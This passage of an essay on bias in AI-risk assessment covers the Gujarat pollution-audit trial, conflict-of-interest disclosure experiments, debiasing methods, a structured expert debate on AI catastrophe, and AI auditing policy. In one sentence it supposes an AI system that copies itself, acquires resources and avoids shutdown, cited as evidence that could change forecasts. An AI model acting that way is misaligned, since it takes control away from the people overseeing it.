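The plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system widened the overall gap, which was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

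The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them still exceeded the limit. These plants risked the most from honest reports, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit. Gujarat adopted the reform in 2015.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that happened then could have caused the jump.

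The trial is better evidence about lying than about motivated reasoning. Many false readings fell just below the limit, and some auditors had apparently measured nothing. Auditors who invent readings know they are doing it, so they can stop when a second inspector might check their work. An evaluator who sincerely interprets an ambiguous AI test result in her client's favour is unaware of her bias, so she wouldn't know to correct it.

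Random assignment and central payment might still help her, because she would no longer have a client to please. The agents in Moore's experiments were biased even when paid a flat fee, but each still represented a buyer or a seller.

Some AI questions are also easier to check than others. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model obeys its operators' limits, much as the colleges repeated the pollution readings, but it cannot measure how much harm AI will do by 2050.

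### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosing conflicts of interest costs much less than setting up a new system of auditing, and it lets the audience decide how much to trust the speaker. Casper and colleagues objected to the undisclosed company ties behind an article on AI policy, arguing that a policymaker who knew of the ties might have read it very differently. Experiments have tested whether knowing about such ties helps.

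The best-known trial is by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), and Cain's dissertation describes it in full. They divided 147 students into advisers and guessers, and asked the guessers to estimate the value of six jars of coins. Guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the guessers a suggested value.

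Some advisers earned money when the guess of a jar's value was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was too high, and for half of these, a note in large type under their advice disclosed this incentive. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| What advisers earned money from | Average advice | Average guess | Average error of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
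| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing advisers' conflict of interest made their advice worse. Advisers exaggerated by about $3 over their private estimates when guessers didn't know of the conflict, and by about $7 when guessers did. Guessers discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but by less than $2.50, which did not offset the extra exaggeration.

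The average guess in the last row is almost exactly right only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were less accurate with disclosure than without it, and the guessers earned less while their advisers earned more.

Each group had only about 20 advisers, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports a very similar result from a second experiment, in which people guessed the selling prices of houses.

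Advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest for two reasons. They may expect listeners to discount the advice and push the figure up to compensate. They may also feel less guilty because the listeners have been warned. A follow-up study strongly supported the second reason, since participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone who knew about the conflict. Support for the first was mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice exaggerated more, but a smaller group became more restrained because they feared listeners would ignore an extreme figure.

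Listeners have trouble with disclosures of conflicts of interest too, because they seldom know how far a conflict has shifted the advice. They may also be unable to ignore a number even if they know it is misleading. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students guessed quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high or too low. These warnings had no significant effect on their answers.

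Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to choose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if the person chose the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended the worse lottery, 52 percent of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81 percent did if the adviser disclosed it. People who knew about the interest trusted the advice less but felt awkward turning it down, because a refusal might look like an accusation.

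This effect weakened when the information came privately from someone else, when people chose out of the adviser's sight, and when they had time to think first. A legislative committee could easily apply this result. Its staff could give members a list of each witness's interests before the hearing, instead of asking an AI executive or a safety campaigner to declare them at the start, and let members decide some days later. Nobody seems to have tested this with legislators, who may be less embarrassed about contradicting a witness than students are about contradicting an adviser.

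Several later experiments produced results more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) discuss three of them in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how good the earlier advice had been and advisers could gain a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

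Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers that the true value lay within a very narrow range. An adviser who suggested a figure outside it was plainly lying, and the listener often found out after the round. In Church and Kuang's experiment, any bad adviser was automatically punished if the listener chose to sanction them. Real advisers can usually say, often truthfully, that they gave their honest opinion.

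Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has a reputation to defend. But anyone can check how narrow the ranges were. His objection also applies strongly to AI, because it is hard to show that a lobbyist is lying when he says a safety rule would do little good, or that a campaigner is lying when she says it would save humanity. Disclosure should work better for a narrower claim, such as how often a model failed a test that others can repeat.

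A second opinion may protect people against biased advice better than a warning does. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to a conflicted adviser when they also heard from an unconflicted one. The effect appeared only when people heard both advisers at once, knew which one had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A legislator who hears from an AI company and then from one of its critics isn't in this position, because each may have an interest in the outcome.

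Loewenstein and colleagues still think people deserve to know about conflicts of interest, but they warn governments not to treat disclosure as a substitute for removing the conflicts.

### Asking people to reason differently

Some interests can't be removed, such as a founder's shares or a campaigner's commitment to a cause, so researchers have also tried to change how people with such interests think.

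Telling people to be fair isn't very effective. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more.

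The difference makes sense if biased people already think they are being fair, because asking them to be fair then gives them nothing new to do. Imagining the opposite result gives them a specific check. Babcock's students had a similar task when they listed the weaknesses of their own case, and their predictions moved closer together afterwards. The method doesn't always work, though, and Spamann's law students stayed biased despite an attempt to correct them.

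An AI company's board could use the same idea by deciding, before a safety test, which results would justify a delay. If the model then failed, the directors would find it harder to dismiss the test as a poor one. They could still change the rule afterwards, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Paying people to be accurate has had mixed results. Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber (2015) found in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* that small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply reduced the gap between what Democrats and Republicans said about facts such as economic trends. But offering 100 euros to German students who had prepared one side of a criminal case did not reduce their bias.

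These results are compatible if payment mainly changes what people say. A Republican who knows that the economy did well under a Democrat may deny it in a survey to support his party, and offering him a dollar for the correct answer is enough to stop him. The law students had probably convinced themselves that their answers were correct, so payment gave them no reason to change them. Some of the partisan gap in surveys about AI may likewise come from people giving answers that support their party rather than answers they believe. Researchers could test this by paying for correct answers to factual questions.

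Christensen and Moynihan tested whether having to explain their decisions in public makes politicians careful. They gave Danish city councillors and members of the public tables comparing public and private care for the elderly. Councillors had an estimated 92 percent chance of reading the table correctly when the result fully suited their views, and a 57 percent chance when it suited them least. For the public, the figures were 83 and 32 percent.

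The researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their answers. In a related experiment, this made both politicians and members of the public think harder about the information. The public then relied less on their prior attitudes, but the politicians relied on theirs more.

Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians have more to lose by seeming inconsistent. Voters and parties expect a councillor who campaigned for private care to keep supporting it, so when asked for reasons she may prepare a defence. Politicians also have more practice at defending a position. Either explanation would apply to a legislator who has taken a public stand for or against AI regulation. The AI executives and campaigners who appear before her also have public positions to defend, but nobody has tested whether they react as the councillors did.

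In *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), Nyhan and Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen American state legislators, warning them that false statements could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. Legislators who got the letters were less likely to receive a bad rating from fact-checkers afterwards. The letters may have made them more careful about what they said without changing what they believed. Such caution would still be useful in a debate about AI, but only for claims that a fact-checker can test.

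### A structured debate about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a long, well-organised discussion would bring people who disagree about AI closer together, as it should if they disagree because they have never properly heard the other side. The test was an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents look for the source of their disagreement.

The project ran in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to a forecasting tournament in which experts on particular dangers had disagreed sharply with generalist forecasters. It had 22 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The "concerned" group were experts on the subject, while most of the sceptics were people with a strong record of forecasting other events.

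At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The median sceptic gave 0.1 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, so the two groups were slightly closer but still far apart.

Unbiased people who start far apart can stay far apart, like the optimist and the pessimist who read the same laboratory report, so the continued disagreement doesn't show that either group was too attached to its opinion to listen. To go from an estimate of 0.12 percent to one of 20 percent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and few arguments about the distant future are that strong.

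Evidence can even widen the gap between two groups that both reason perfectly. If both saw something ten times as likely to happen if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not, the sceptics should raise their estimate of the risk from 0.12 to about 1.2 percent, and the concerned should raise theirs from 20 to about 71 percent. The gap would grow from 20 to 70 percentage points. Participants who already knew the main arguments also had little reason to change their estimates when they heard them again.

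Neither group changed its views much, which does suggest overconfidence. A sceptic who thought the concerned experts were as careful and well informed as she was should have become less sure when they disagreed with her, and the same goes for the experts. Each group apparently trusted its own judgement more than the other's. People often overrate their own judgement, but the sceptics could also defend their confidence by pointing to their forecasting record, and the experts by pointing to their knowledge of AI.

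The project couldn't separate these explanations because participants' opinions and jobs were not randomly assigned. It also had no useful way to reward participants for correct predictions about 2100.

The trial did help to locate the disagreement. The groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or in well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause one of these, and the median concerned participant 40 percent. So the sceptics thought AI could do serious harm, but mostly doubted that it would cause a catastrophe this century.

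Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) give a similar example in *Why They Disagree*, their study of podcast discussions. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regarded human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do at the time, but they disagreed about how quickly it would improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

The participants in the adversarial collaboration also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was an evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

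These predictions could test bias better than the debate did. Each participant has said in advance how much a certain event should change their forecast. If the event happens and the sceptics don't change their forecasts, or the deadline passes without it and the concerned don't change theirs, they will have fallen short of their own standard. Lilley and Wheaton found this pattern when people learned unwelcome political facts. A participant might have a good reason, such as other news that pointed the opposite way, but would have to explain it.

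### How arrangements for auditing AI compare

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when the plants they audited could no longer choose or pay them and someone else checked their work. The plants then polluted less because the regulator received the reports and could punish polluters. AI auditing arrangements differ in how many of these features they have.

Laws such as Illinois's SB 315 require companies to undergo audits. Gujarat had such a law for more than a decade before the trial, but plants paid for reports that the regulator thought were useless. An AI developer that can pick its auditor and negotiate the fee has the same power over the auditor as those plants had, even if the auditor is formally independent.

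A registry of auditors, the idea behind California's AB 1405, can help customers and officials find qualified people, and can expose those who do bad work. But Gujarat also certified its auditors. Certification shows that an auditor can find faults, but it does little to make her report them if the company paying her doesn't want them reported.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An honest auditor might still persuade a board to fix a fault, but the board would not face penalties like those that apparently led Gujarat's dirtiest plants to cut their pollution.

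Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Companies hold much of the evidence about their models, a problem that the other measures don't address. Evaluators inside the company could solve it because they can see unpublished tests.

The evaluator may also come to see things as the company's engineers do. In Moore's experiments, a few minutes of friendly conversation with a client did not significantly change an agent's bias, but nobody has tested the effect of working beside a client for a year. Because the arrangement depends on a promise, a company could also stop admitting evaluators whose reports it disliked. A rule that let a regulator choose the evaluators, pay them from a fund and receive their findings directly would remove most of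 that power.

Such a system would be harder to run for AI than for factories. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so the researchers could assign auditors to plants at random. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and the few groups able to test them may depend on those companies for work or on foundations concerned about AI risk. An evaluator funded by such a foundation could be too ready to find danger, and one who hopes for a company's business could be too slow to find it. Auditors in Gujarat earned a bonus when their readings matched a second reading, and a similar bonus for AI evaluators would discourage them from either overstating or understating danger.

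The findings also need to reach someone who can act on them. A bad result may change nothing if only the company sees the report, but criminals could learn how to misuse the model if the full report is public. A regulator could receive the full version and publish a summary, provided it has staff who can tell whether the summary is fair.
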